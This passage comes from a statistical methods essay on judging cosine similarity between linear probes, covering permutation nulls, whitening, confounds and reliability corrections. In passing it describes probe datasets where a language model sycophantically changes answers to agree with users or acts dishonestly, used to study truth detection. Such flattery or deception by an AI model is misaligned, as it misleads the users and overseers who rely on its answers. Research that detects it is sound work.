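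Activations at some positions can't encode the concept. In a left-to-right model, "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" have identical activations up to "in". The pair's difference there is zero, and its cosine with anything is undefined. If one probe pools several positions, and true statements tend to be longer than false ones, the probe can also learn position. Shuffling labels across whole statements would break the link between label and position, so a position effect could look like a truth effect. Using one fixed position per statement avoids the problem.

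Another difficulty arises when the label changes within a text, for example when a character lies in some passages and is honest in others. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations and usually the same label. Research on speech and the brain has the same problem across time instead of token position. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) uses brain activity recorded from 121 people listening to a story. The researchers reconstructed the loudness of the speech from the recordings and correlated the reconstruction with the actual loudness in five-second windows. They then compared four ways of producing null correlations.

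| Null | What happens to the speech signal | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffling | its time samples go into random order | by far the narrowest |
| Circular shifting | it slides along, and the end wraps round to the start | a non-zero mean and a second bump at high correlations |
| Phase scrambling | each frequency keeps its strength but gets random timing | broad and smooth |
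| Misalignment | a real segment from elsewhere in the recording replaces it | a single clean peak |

Random shuffling destroys the signal's slow rise and fall, so the result hardly resembles anything a brain could track, and the test becomes too lenient. Circular shifting preserves the rise and fall, but a small shift leaves the signal almost in place. Loudness stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds, so 100 independent shifts need more than four minutes of speech. Geirnaert and colleagues recommend misalignment because its null signals are real speech with natural variation. They also stress that the four methods test different null hypotheses, so none is simply the most accurate.

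We can adapt misalignment to probes by pairing each text's activations with the label sequence of another text of similar length, then refitting the probe. This preserves the lengths of the lying and honest passages. The baseline would still be misleading if all the texts had the same plot, with the lies always near the end, because the borrowed labels would largely match the real ones. Geirnaert and colleagues keep their decoder fixed and replace only the speech because they are testing the reconstruction rather than the training. A cosine between probes requires refitting because we are testing the fitted direction.

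They also require every null distribution to have a mean of zero. This makes sense for a brain signal and an unrelated piece of speech, but it would be wrong for two vectors that share negative examples, or for two layers that process the same prompts. In those cases, the expected cosine is above zero even when the labels are meaningless.

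## Does a covariance-weighted similarity remove the need for a permutation baseline?

Probes trained on shuffled labels align with real ones because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Some researchers therefore weight each direction in the cosine by how much the activations vary along it. This restores the narrow null distribution of random directions for one kind of probe when there is plenty of data, but it can make the null several times wider for difference-in-means probes.

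### Weighting by the covariance or by its inverse

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues define the Mahalanobis cosine between two weight vectors a and b as

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the data on which the probes are tested. A probe gives each activation x the score a·x. Over the test data, aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and aᵀΣa is the variance of one probe's scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore exactly the correlation between the two sets of scores.

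Covariance-weighted similarity can differ a lot from the plain cosine. Eldagla and colleagues fitted two directions on separate halves of their users and found a weighted similarity of 0.92 and a plain cosine of 0.37.

The Mahalanobis cosine is also the plain cosine between two probes' weights after whitening. Whitening multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2), which gives them equal variance in every direction, so we have to multiply each probe's weights by Σ^(1/2) to keep its scores unchanged. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) recommends whitening for tests of bias in word embeddings, because high-variance directions dominate the plain cosine and can hide differences along the others.

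A difference in means is a difference between activations, so whitening multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2) instead. The cosine then weights directions by the inverse covariance, the opposite of the Mahalanobis cosine. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this weighting to compare two directions at each layer, and reports values from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 near the end. It estimates each covariance from 600 hidden states and adds 0.001 to every variance so that the matrix can be inverted. But 600 states vary along at most 599 directions. In every other direction the variance is only the added 0.001, which gives a weight of 1,000, so any part of a vector that lies in those directions can dominate the result.

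Whitening has an advantage for comparing unembeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to output tokens. Nielsen and Grivas, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that for any two unembeddings there is another model with identical output probabilities in which their cosine is 1 or −1. For example, adding the same vector to every unembedding leaves the probabilities unchanged but can move the cosine almost anywhere. Centring removes such shifts, and whitening also removes the effect of stretching the space. The Mahalanobis cosine has a similar advantage for probes, since it doesn't depend on whether a pipeline rescaled the coordinates before training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) nevertheless treats whitening as one choice of metric among others.

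### Predicting transfer between kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues studied when a truth probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. They collected about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical and fictional) and 4,000 short descriptions of right and wrong actions. They added a dataset in which the model changes its answer to agree with a user, another in which it has been told to act dishonestly, and three existing honesty benchmarks. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. They trained lightly penalised logistic probes on activations averaged over each answer.

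They measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe trained on definitional statements reached 0.99 on empirical ones, while a probe trained on the sycophantic answers reached only 0.60 on definitional statements. Plain cosines were near zero for most pairs of probes, including some that transferred well.

| Measure | R² with transfer AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | R² in five simulated datasets |
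|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis cosine | 0.98 | 0.957 to 0.999 |
| Plain cosine | 0.56 | 0.012 to 0.553 |

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte attribute the gap to noise in thousands of directions with little variance. The data has 8,192 dimensions, but few are effective (fewer than 100 in the main text, fewer than 200 in the appendix). They found the same strong linear relationship in eight conditions that varied the model, layer and concept. Their theory assumes normally distributed scores, but the relationship stayed linear on data they built to violate that assumption.

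An R² of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the two quantities are nearly the same thing. Suppose that b is the LDA probe for the test data and that its scores have correlation R with the labels. The errors of the best linear predictor are uncorrelated with every linear score, so another probe's scores have correlation ρR with the labels, where ρ is the Mahalanobis cosine between the probes. If each class's scores are normal with equal variance and the classes are balanced, then

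AUROC = Φ(√2 ρR / √(1 − ρ²R²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (our own derivation). With R = 0.9, Mahalanobis cosines of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.63, 0.76, 0.90 and 1.00, which is almost a straight line. The high R² shows that the Mahalanobis cosine is a good substitute for transfer. It does not show that two probes with a high value share a direction.

Two orthogonal probes can have a high Mahalanobis cosine. If both sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the labels and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.81, whatever the angle between the weights. This happens in real models too. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this. This made the first five directions orthogonal, yet each one classified every domain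 well. So correlated scores are not enough to show that cities and translations share one truth direction.

### The null for each combination of probe and measure

A weighted cosine is a plain cosine between transformed vectors, so the earlier formulas still apply. For a shuffled ridge probe, weighting by the covariance multiplies the null variance along a component with variance s by s, and weighting by the inverse divides it by s:

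- plain cosine: s/(s + λ)²
- weighted by the covariance: s²/(s + λ)²
- weighted by the inverse: 1/(s + λ)²

When the probe is fit with no penalty on more statements than dimensions, it gives the LDA direction, and the middle expression equals 1 for every component. The transformed shuffled probe then has no preferred direction, and its cosine with any real probe has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) reports the same spread for cosines between whitened word embeddings.

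For a difference in means, the null variance is already proportional to s. Weighting by the covariance makes it proportional to s², which gives the strongest components even more weight. The table shows the values of the three expressions for the worked spectrum, using the same covariance for fitting and weighting. These derivations and calculations are our own.

| Probe | Plain cosine | Weighted by the covariance | Weighted by the inverse |
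|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, or ridge with almost no penalty | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Ridge, λ = 40 | 0.023 | 0.245 | 0.016 |
| Ridge, λ = 400 | 0.063 | 0.663 | 0.016 |
| Ridge, λ = 4,000 | 0.123 | 0.844 | 0.016 |
| Difference in means | 0.141 | 0.865 | 0.016 |

(Each entry is the standard deviation of the cosine between two shuffled probes.)

For the difference in means, weighting by the covariance raises the null standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.64, according to a numerical calculation. The formula gives 0.87, but it overestimates the standard deviation when one component dominates. Even at 0.64, about six in ten pairs of meaningless differences in means would have a Mahalanobis cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

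The inverse weighting looks safe in every row only because this spectrum has no extremely weak components. If 100 of the weak components had a variance of 0.005 instead of 0.5, the value for LDA would rise from 0.016 to 0.10, while the value for the difference in means would stay at 0.016. Covariance weighting is therefore the matching measure for LDA weights, and inverse weighting is the matching measure for differences in means. When the covariances are equal, these two pairings give the same number, because whitening turns an LDA probe into the whitened difference in means.

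Even a matched pair can have a wide null, because the weighting usually comes from one dataset and the shuffled probe may come from another. Suppose the city and translation statements share the worked spectrum, except that each dataset's strongest component has variance 400 in that dataset and 0.5 in the other. We weight by the translations' covariance and shuffle the city labels. An LDA probe fitted to the cities puts a lot of weight on directions where the cities hardly vary, including the translations' strongest component. If that component supplies a quarter of the variance in the real translation probe's scores, the null standard deviation is 0.20, compared with 0.016 if we shuffle the translation labels instead.

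Having fewer statements than dimensions causes a similar problem. With 100 statements, an unpenalised probe reproduces its shuffled labels exactly. On those same statements, its Mahalanobis cosine with a fixed probe is the correlation between the shuffled labels and the fixed probe's scores, which has a standard deviation of 1/√99, or 0.10. On new statements from the worked spectrum, we calculate a standard deviation of about 0.19 for two shuffled probes trained on separate sets of 100, compared with 0.018 for their plain cosine. This happens because the weak components act as a penalty, as they did for the plain cosine. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues had about 1,200 statements per kind of truth in 8,192 dimensions, so we shouldn't assume a null of 1/√d for their probes either.

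The penalty matters for one of their comparisons. In Llama models, probes for sycophantic lying are less similar to other truth probes after chat training than before it. For two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when they raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 1. A stronger penalty widens the null for the Mahalanobis cosine, and chat training may also change the covariance. A separate permutation null for each model and penalty would show how much of the original similarity exceeded chance.

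Covariance weighting changes the permutation baseline but doesn't remove the need for one. A null calculated for one combination of similarity measure and estimator can be wrong by a factor of ten or more for another. The only change to the permutation procedure is to compute the weighted cosine after each refit, using the same weighting matrix every time.

### The dispute over orthogonality after whitening

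Whitening also complicates claims that two directions are unrelated. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that models represent hierarchies of concepts as orthogonal directions. For example, the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal". They reasoned that making an output more animal-like should not also make it more likely to be a mammal than a bird.

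They tested this on the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They whitened the unembeddings, took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category with a variant of LDA. The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were close to zero with whitening, as predicted, but not without it.

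In reply, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on meaningless categories, each a list of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and on unembeddings from an untrained model. They found the same geometry in both cases. Words for joy also scattered around zero on the "sadness" axis, although one might expect opposites to have negative cosines.

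*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* attributes the result to whitening. When there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy then has the predicted geometry. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately, with typical cosines of about 1/√d, or 0.022. A cosine near zero is expected under this null, so it can't be evidence against it.

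Park and colleagues added controls in a later version.

| Control | Cosine between parent and child minus parent |
|---|---|
| Real categories | close to 0 |
| A random category in place of the parent | far from 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings, all words | close to 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings, a separate 70% of the words for each category | about −0.2 |
| Real unembeddings, a separate 70% of the words for each category | close to 0 |

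The random-parent control shows that high dimensionality alone doesn't produce the pattern. The parent vector appears on both sides of the comparison with opposite signs, so the comparison gives a cosine of −1/√2, or −0.71, for two unrelated vectors of equal length (our calculation).

Shuffled unembeddings gave zero for another reason. The shuffle assigns the word vectors at random but keeps every child category inside its parent, which is enough to give zero. Park and colleagues show why, using averages of random vectors in place of the LDA estimates. In their simplified case, the child is the average of N_a random vectors, and the parent is the average of those vectors and N_b more.

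1. The squared length of the parent is about d/(N_a + N_b).
2. The inner product of child and parent comes only from the shared vectors, and it is also about d/(N_a + N_b).
3. Subtracting one from the other leaves zero, so the parent is orthogonal to the child minus the parent.

Golechha and colleagues' nonsense categories were nested in the same way, which probably explains much of their result.

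Using a separate 70% sample for each category prevents this cancellation. The parent's squared length then includes more sampling noise than the child and parent share. For pure noise, we calculate a cosine of −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 if it has three times as many. These values match the −0.2 in the shuffled control. Real categories stay near zero because their words have a strong common component, which makes the sampling noise relatively small.

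The reply therefore shows that real categories have reproducible vectors. Two other controls support this more directly, with results that don't follow from whitening or nesting. Park and colleagues fitted a category's vector on 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections near the predicted value of 1, compared with about 0 for shuffled unembeddings. Sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" also had similar vectors, and shuffling removed that similarity.

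The controls don't show that orthogonality depends on meaningful subcategories. If we split the real animal words into arbitrary groups, each group's average would be the animal average plus noise. That noise would be nearly orthogonal to the animal vector, so the arbitrary groups would pass the same test (again our own argument). The missing control is a shuffle within each parent category, which keeps the animal words together and randomises only which of them count as mammals.

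Even genuine hierarchical geometry need not reflect a mechanism for reasoning about categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive it from the fact that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. Their theory predicts that the strongest principal components separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate finer branches. They found this pattern in word embeddings built from co-occurrence counts and in Gemma's unembeddings.

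This kind of whitening also failed a stricter test in *Concepts Whisper* (2026), which used it to align representations between languages in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening along the directions from the unembedding covariance gave no measurable improvement over whitening along random directions with the same spectrum. This control separates the effect of the choice of directions from the effect of rescaling by unequal amounts.

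### Testing one probe on the other's data

If the Mahalanobis cosine mainly reflects transfer, we can measure transfer directly. We train the city probe, score the translations with it, and compute the AUROC against their real labels. This requires no second probe and no choice of inner product. AUROC is usually better than accuracy here, because a probe can rank the translations perfectly and still get half of them wrong if its constant b puts the threshold in the wrong place.

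Transfer still needs a baseline, and the baseline depends on which labels we shuffle.

**Shuffling the translation labels** leaves the city probe and its scores unchanged, so nothing has to be refitted. With n₁ true and n₀ false translations, the null AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

For 50 true and 50 false translations, this is 0.058. It doesn't depend on the activations, so the test is easy to run. But the test only shows whether the city probe's scores are related to truth in the translations, so a probe trained on meaningless city labels could pass.

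Shuffling the city labels and refitting the probe tests whether the real city labels were needed. The null AUROC again has a mean of 0.5, because reversing all the labels reverses the probe, but its spread now depends on which direction separates true from false translations in the activations. Suppose both datasets have the same components and the spectrum from the worked example, and the gap between true and false translations supplies 304 of the 400 units of variance along the strongest component. Nearly every shuffled difference in means has a large positive or negative projection onto that component, so by our calculation about half of the shuffled city probes would have an AUROC above 0.95 or below 0.05 on the translations.

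An AUROC of 0.95 would be weak evidence in that case, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.25. If the class gap instead accounted for the same proportion of variance along one of the fifteen weaker components, a typical shuffled probe's AUROC would be only about 0.04 away from 0.5. Real datasets differ in whether the classes separate along the strongest components. The top two components separate true from false statements in Marks and Tegmark's larger models, whereas Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found true and false statements mixed along the strongest components of their data.

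To test a claim that truth transfers from cities to translations, we would run both shuffles and report the larger p-value, as with the cosine. We would also test transfer from translations to cities, because the two AUROCs can differ.

Transfer between domains can't replace the cosine for claims about steering. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it judged correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the incorrect one by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, even though general directions classified truth well in every domain.

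## What follows when an observed cosine passes or fails the test?

Suppose the city and translation probes pass both permutation tests, meaning that shuffling either set of labels rarely gives a cosine as high as the real one. Then the alignment depends on both sets of labels, and the covariance of the activations doesn't explain it alone. We still don't know whether the labels matter because they are about truth.

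For example, true statements might be longer than false ones in both datasets. Each difference in means would then have a component along the direction that tracks statement length. If that component supplies half of each difference's squared norm, and the remaining components are orthogonal to each other, the cosine is 0.5 even though the two directions share nothing related to truth. As with the European cities earlier, a free shuffle doesn't rule this out, so a cosine of 0.5 could easily pass the test. Sentiment and topic can have the same effect.

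### Chemical properties and string length

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, looked for this problem in a chemistry model. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a vector and then reconstructs the input from that vector, on about 794,000 molecules written as strings of symbols. They then fitted linear regressions on the 256-dimensional vectors to predict chemical properties and four features of the strings: length, branch symbols, ring symbols and the variety of symbols. The number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) had a rank correlation of 0.976 with string length, so a probe for heavy atoms could mostly be tracking length.

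When Elabid and colleagues permuted the property values and refitted the probes, the share of variance explained on new molecules (R²) fell to about zero. They used a weaker baseline for alignment. For each property direction, they took the largest absolute cosine with any of the four string-feature directions and compared it with the same maximum for random directions. The median property's maximum was far above that baseline, which we estimate is about 0.09 for a typical random direction.

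A permutation null would show how closely probes fitted by unpenalised regression align with string features when the property values are shuffled. With over 600,000 training molecules, the weights of shuffled probes should lie mostly along directions in which the vectors hardly vary. If the length probe lies along directions with more variance, the permutation null is narrower than the random one, and the evidence is stronger than it looks. If the length probe also relies on low-variance directions, the permutation null could be much wider than the random one. Each shuffle would have to repeat the step of taking the largest of four cosines.

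To remove the string features, they predicted each property from all four, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new probe to what was left.

| Property | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.655 |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 |
| Fat solubility (cLogP) | 0.797 | 0.686 |
| Share of saturated carbons | 0.895 | 0.831 |

Alignment with the string features also fell, but the median stayed above the random baseline. The remaining alignment can occur without leftover confounding. The adjusted properties are uncorrelated with the string features, and if the vectors predict those features almost perfectly, least squares makes the two probes' scores nearly uncorrelated. Their Mahalanobis cosine is then close to zero, but their plain cosine can take any value because it ignores the covariance (our own argument). Shuffling the adjusted values and refitting would show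 how large a plain cosine to expect from an unrelated target.

The cosines between property probes closely followed the correlations between the properties themselves, with one striking exception.

| Pair of properties | Correlation between values | Cosine between probes |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight, heavy atoms | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Polar surface area, hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Saturated carbons, aromatic rings | −0.67 | −0.68 |
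| Spiro atoms, bridgehead atoms (two ways for rings to join) | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The properties all come from the same molecules, so the matching null is centred on the correlation between their values, as it was for the truth and sentiment labels. The cosine of 0.94 is therefore close to what meaningless values with a correlation of 0.95 would give. The 0.60 is the surprising result, but it is provisional because those two probes explain only 9% and 15% of the variance in their properties, and nobody has measured the spread of the null.

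Matching the data is another way to test a confound. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) used shuffled labels to test the fitting procedure, and separately matched responses on token count to test whether length explained the gap between two groups of responses. One could also match the city statements on length before fitting a probe.

### What a failure shows

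A failed test doesn't mean that the two directions are unrelated, because background variance or the leaked class gap can make the null wide.

In the worked spectrum, suppose we shuffle the city labels and the translation probe lies along the strongest component. A cosine then has to exceed about 0.54 to pass a one-sided 5% test. Two directions with a true cosine of 0.5 would usually fail, even though they share a quarter of their squared length.

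We can find out which alignments a test can detect by planting a direction with a known cosine and counting how often the test detects it.

1. Subtract each class's mean from the city activations, which removes the real gap.
2. Assign new labels at random, following the design of the real ones.
3. Choose a true cosine c. Let u be the translation probe, scaled to length 1, and v a random unit vector orthogonal to it. Set t = c·u + √(1 − c²)·v.
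4. Add ½g·t to the activations labelled "true" and subtract it from those labelled "false", where g is the length of the real gap.
5. Run the whole permutation test, including every refit, and record whether it passes.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 several hundred times for each value of c.

The share of passes is the test's power at that cosine. When g is zero, about 5% of runs should pass, which checks the false positive rate. These steps assume a difference-in-means probe. A ridge probe would tilt away from t, so the planted gap should point along (W + λI)t instead, where W is the within-class covariance.

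We calculated the approximate power for the worked spectrum, assuming that a planted gap supplies 10% of the total variance and that v lies along weak components.

| Translation probe | True cosine | 5% threshold | Power, 100 statements | Power, 10,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| along the strongest component | 0.5 | 0.55 | 17% | near 0% |
| along the strongest component | 0.6 | 0.57 | 55% | near 100% |
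| along the strongest component | 0.7 | 0.59 | 91% | near 100% |
| along one of the fifteen | 0.3 | 0.23 | 98% | near 100% |

More data can reduce the test's power. With 10,000 statements, the observed cosine settles at 0.50, while the threshold stays at 0.55 because this null distribution doesn't narrow as the sample grows. Adding more statements won't make that alignment pass, but the test easily detects a true cosine of 0.3 with a probe along a weaker component.

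The planted gap raises the threshold only slightly here, so most of the null distribution's width comes from background variance. For paired steering vectors like those in *SteerCheck*, leakage of the gap into the null distribution can be the main problem.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* includes a similar check for measures that compare whole representations. The check used pairs of random datasets with an added shared signal of varying strength, and 200 permutations per pair. Detection rose quickly with signal strength, and the false positive rate without a signal stayed at or below 5%.

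### Noise lowers a cosine

Sampling error can also produce a low cosine. A probe fitted to a finite sample equals the direction that unlimited data would give plus an error. Errors from separate samples point in unrelated directions, which lowers the cosine between the probes.

1. Write the estimated direction as w + e, where the error e averages zero and has an average squared length of σ².
2. For two estimates from separate samples of the same size, the inner product averages ‖w‖² and each squared length averages ‖w‖² + σ². Their cosine is therefore about r = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + σ²), which is the reliability of the direction.
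3. Splitting one dataset in half doubles σ², so the split-half cosine is h = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + 2σ²). Eliminating σ² gives r = 2h/(1 + h), known as the Spearman–Brown formula.
4. For two different directions with a true cosine of c and reliabilities r₁ and r₂, noise leaves the average inner product unchanged but lengthens both vectors. The observed cosine is about c·√(r₁r₂).

If the city probe and the translation probe each have a split-half cosine of 0.6, each has a reliability of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 when trained on the full dataset. A true cosine of 0.8 between them would then appear as 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Even if the true directions were identical, the expected cosine would be only 0.75, the reliability ceiling.

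The ceiling on the cosine between two noisy directions can be low. Eldagla and colleagues' shared preference direction had a split-half cosine of 0.37, which implies a reliability of 0.54. A cosine of 0.5 between that direction and an equally noisy one would be close to the maximum.

A low cosine is better evidence of a real difference when reliability is high. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this argument for correlations. Irrelevant text in a prompt changed which questions models answered correctly, and the pattern of affected questions was almost uncorrelated between models. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, every model's pattern had a reliability of at least 0.75. Noise could therefore have shrunk a true correlation by at most about a quarter, too little to explain correlations near zero.

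The reliabilities used to correct a correlation have to come from the same amount of data as the correlation itself. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) divides a correlation measured on pooled halves by reliabilities measured on single halves, so it calls the result a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate. In the example above, this mismatch would turn the observed 0.6 into 1.0 instead of 0.8. The paper also classes effects with a split-half reliability below 0.3 as unresolvable, and doesn't treat a small correlation with them as evidence of no association.

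*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) avoids the mismatch by using halves throughout. For probes, this means fitting two half-sample directions per dataset, averaging the cosines between datasets, and dividing by the geometric mean of the two within-dataset cosines. If only one direction is noisy, the correction uses only that direction's reliability. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares a noisy brain measurement with a vision model that has no measurement noise. The brain measurement's split-half reliability of 0.578 becomes 0.732 for the full dataset, and dividing by √0.732 raises the observed correlation from 0.390 to 0.456.

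A reliability estimate from a single split also depends on how the data happened to be divided. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual practice of averaging the corrected reliability over many random splits.

### When the correction fails

Dividing by a small, uncertain number can give absurd results. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) took two measures of how hard images are for a network to learn, each averaged over two training runs, and correlated them within each of 100 image classes. The standard correction returned correlations beyond ±1 in 70 classes, the largest about 24,000. They also proved that the correction's average squared error is infinite under mild conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs.

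Li and Ni apply the correction only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities. For probes, we suggest a permutation test on the split-half cosine itself. In the worked spectrum, two differences in means fitted to shuffled labels have a cosine above 0.20 about 5% of the time, so a split-half cosine of 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. A split-half cosine of 0.15 would imply a reliability of 0.26, and the correction would then turn an observed cosine of 0.3 between two such probes into 1.15, which is impossible.

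The correction also assumes independent errors. Li and Ni found that two scores from the same training run shared noise, which inflated their correlation. Probes fitted on the same statements also share noise, so their cosine is already too high, and dividing by the reliabilities enlarges it further.

Bootstrap stability is not a substitute for split halves. Elabid and colleagues refitted each probe on 100 resamples of its training data and found median cosines close to 1 with the original direction for nearly all properties. Cosines that high do indicate little noise. But each refit includes the original estimate's error, so by the same reasoning as above, the typical cosine is 1/√(2 − r), which is 0.71 even for a difference in means fitted to meaningless labels. A stable direction can also track length rather than the intended property, as Elabid and colleagues warn.

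### Two studies that used a ceiling

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied a ceiling to directions in language models. They gave four models descriptions of 768 patients and asked whether each patient had a high or low risk of diabetes. In the prompt, they specified how much worse one kind of error was than the other, for example that a missed case was 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

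One difference in means compares prompts with a 20-fold and a 2-fold penalty for missed cases, and another compares prompts with 20-fold and 2-fold penalties for false alarms. The two differences should point in opposite directions if the model represents which error matters more, and in the same direction if it represents only the size of the number.

Liu, Ding and colleagues estimated the highest cosine they could expect by splitting the patients in half and comparing the same direction estimated in each half. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of error stayed close to this ceiling for the first 30 layers, then fell to about 0.8. The early layers therefore showed no evidence of two distinct directions, while the later layers added something specific to each kind of error. A direction fitted for one kind of error still ranked the larger number above the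 smaller one for the other kind.

Their ceiling is approximate. It is somewhat too low because it comes from half-samples, while the compared directions used all the training patients. The compared directions also shared patients, which can raise their cosine. Their plots mark chance as ±1/√d, the random-direction null. A wider null would not change the main conclusion, which depends on the ceiling and the sign of the cosine.

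Two concepts can remain distinguishable in a model even when the cosine between their directions is at the ceiling. In Kuli's comparison between separate halves of the speakers, anger had a cosine of 0.60 with surprise and 0.65 with itself. From the reported margins, surprise's cosine with itself must be between 0.61 and 0.65. By our own calculation, correcting for noise raises the cosine between anger and surprise to about 0.92 to 0.95. A classifier at the same layer still distinguished angry from surprised speech with 88% accuracy on new speakers. The two emotions differ from neutral speech in nearly the same way, but the small remaining difference is enough to separate them. The overlap was a practical problem in steering, where the anger direction produced speech that an emotion classifier rated more happy than angry.

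### Null-calibrated scores

A researcher who compares many pairs may want one number that already accounts for chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* defines such a score:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ))

Here s is the observed similarity, s_max is its largest possible value, and τ is the permutation test's threshold at level α, usually 5%. A similarity at or below τ scores 0, and perfect similarity still scores 1.

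A prominent earlier finding was that vision and language models become more alike as the language models become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between capability and linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours.

A probe cosine's score depends heavily on the null. The table gives our calculation for an observed cosine of 0.60 in the worked spectrum.

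| Null | Threshold at 5% | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Both sets of labels shuffled | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| City labels shuffled, translation probe along the strongest component | 0.54 | 0.13 |

At a level of 1%, the last threshold rises to 0.67 and the score drops to zero. A low calibrated score can therefore mean a weak alignment, a wide null or a strict level. A score of zero also doesn't distinguish a cosine that narrowly missed the threshold from a strongly negative one. This matters for probes because a negative cosine can be a finding. The paper recommends reporting the p-value alongside the score. It also acknowledges that similarity has no ground-truth scale and that the guarantees depend on exchangeability.

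Noisy probes can't reach a cosine of 1, so we suggest using the reliability ceiling as s_max. With a ceiling of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.20, a cosine of 0.60 scores 0.73, compared with 0.50 if s_max is 1. Comparing the ceiling with the threshold is useful even without the score. If the ceiling is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.54, even identical directions will usually fail the test.

### What to report

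Researchers should report which labels they shuffled, in what units, and what they refitted after each shuffle. Qin and colleagues fixed four permutation nulls for their axis of social scale, described each one, and reported that the two largest levels of role were not significantly separated in these nulls. It also helps to report how a null differs from the real fit, as Eftekharizadeh did in noting that the shuffled labels linked far more pairs of answer options than the real ones.

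The full spread of the null is more informative than a p-value. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes*, all seven label-shuffle tests gave p = 0.010, the smallest value that 100 shuffles allow. But the published null ranges show that the observed gap was about three times the upper end of the null's 95% range in one case and about eight times in another.

An interval shows how precisely the data determine the cosine. It should come from resampling whole independent units, such as documents. If both probes have a reliability of 0.75 and their observed cosine is 0.60, we calculate that the resampled cosines average only about 0.48. The interval should therefore be centred on the observed cosine, as it is in Sikora and colleagues' work.

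The table shows a complete report for the running example, with invented numbers.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Observed cosine | 0.45, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Null | 9,999 shuffles of the city labels within continents, refitting the city probe each time; then the same number of free shuffles of the translation labels |
| Spread of the null | city shuffles: mean 0.01, middle 95% from −0.23 to 0.25, maximum 0.41 |
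| p-value | 0.0001 for the city labels and 0.0004 for the translation labels, so 0.0004 overall |
| Split-half cosines | 0.60 for cities, 0.70 for translations |
| Reliability ceiling | √(0.75 × 0.82) = 0.79 |
| Cosine corrected for noise | 0.45/0.79 = 0.57 |
| Confounds | cosine of 0.43 after matching true and false statements on length |

If the result had not been significant, the report would also need to state the test's power, for example as the smallest planted cosine that the test detects 80% of the time. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the alignment is absent or the test was too weak to detect it.
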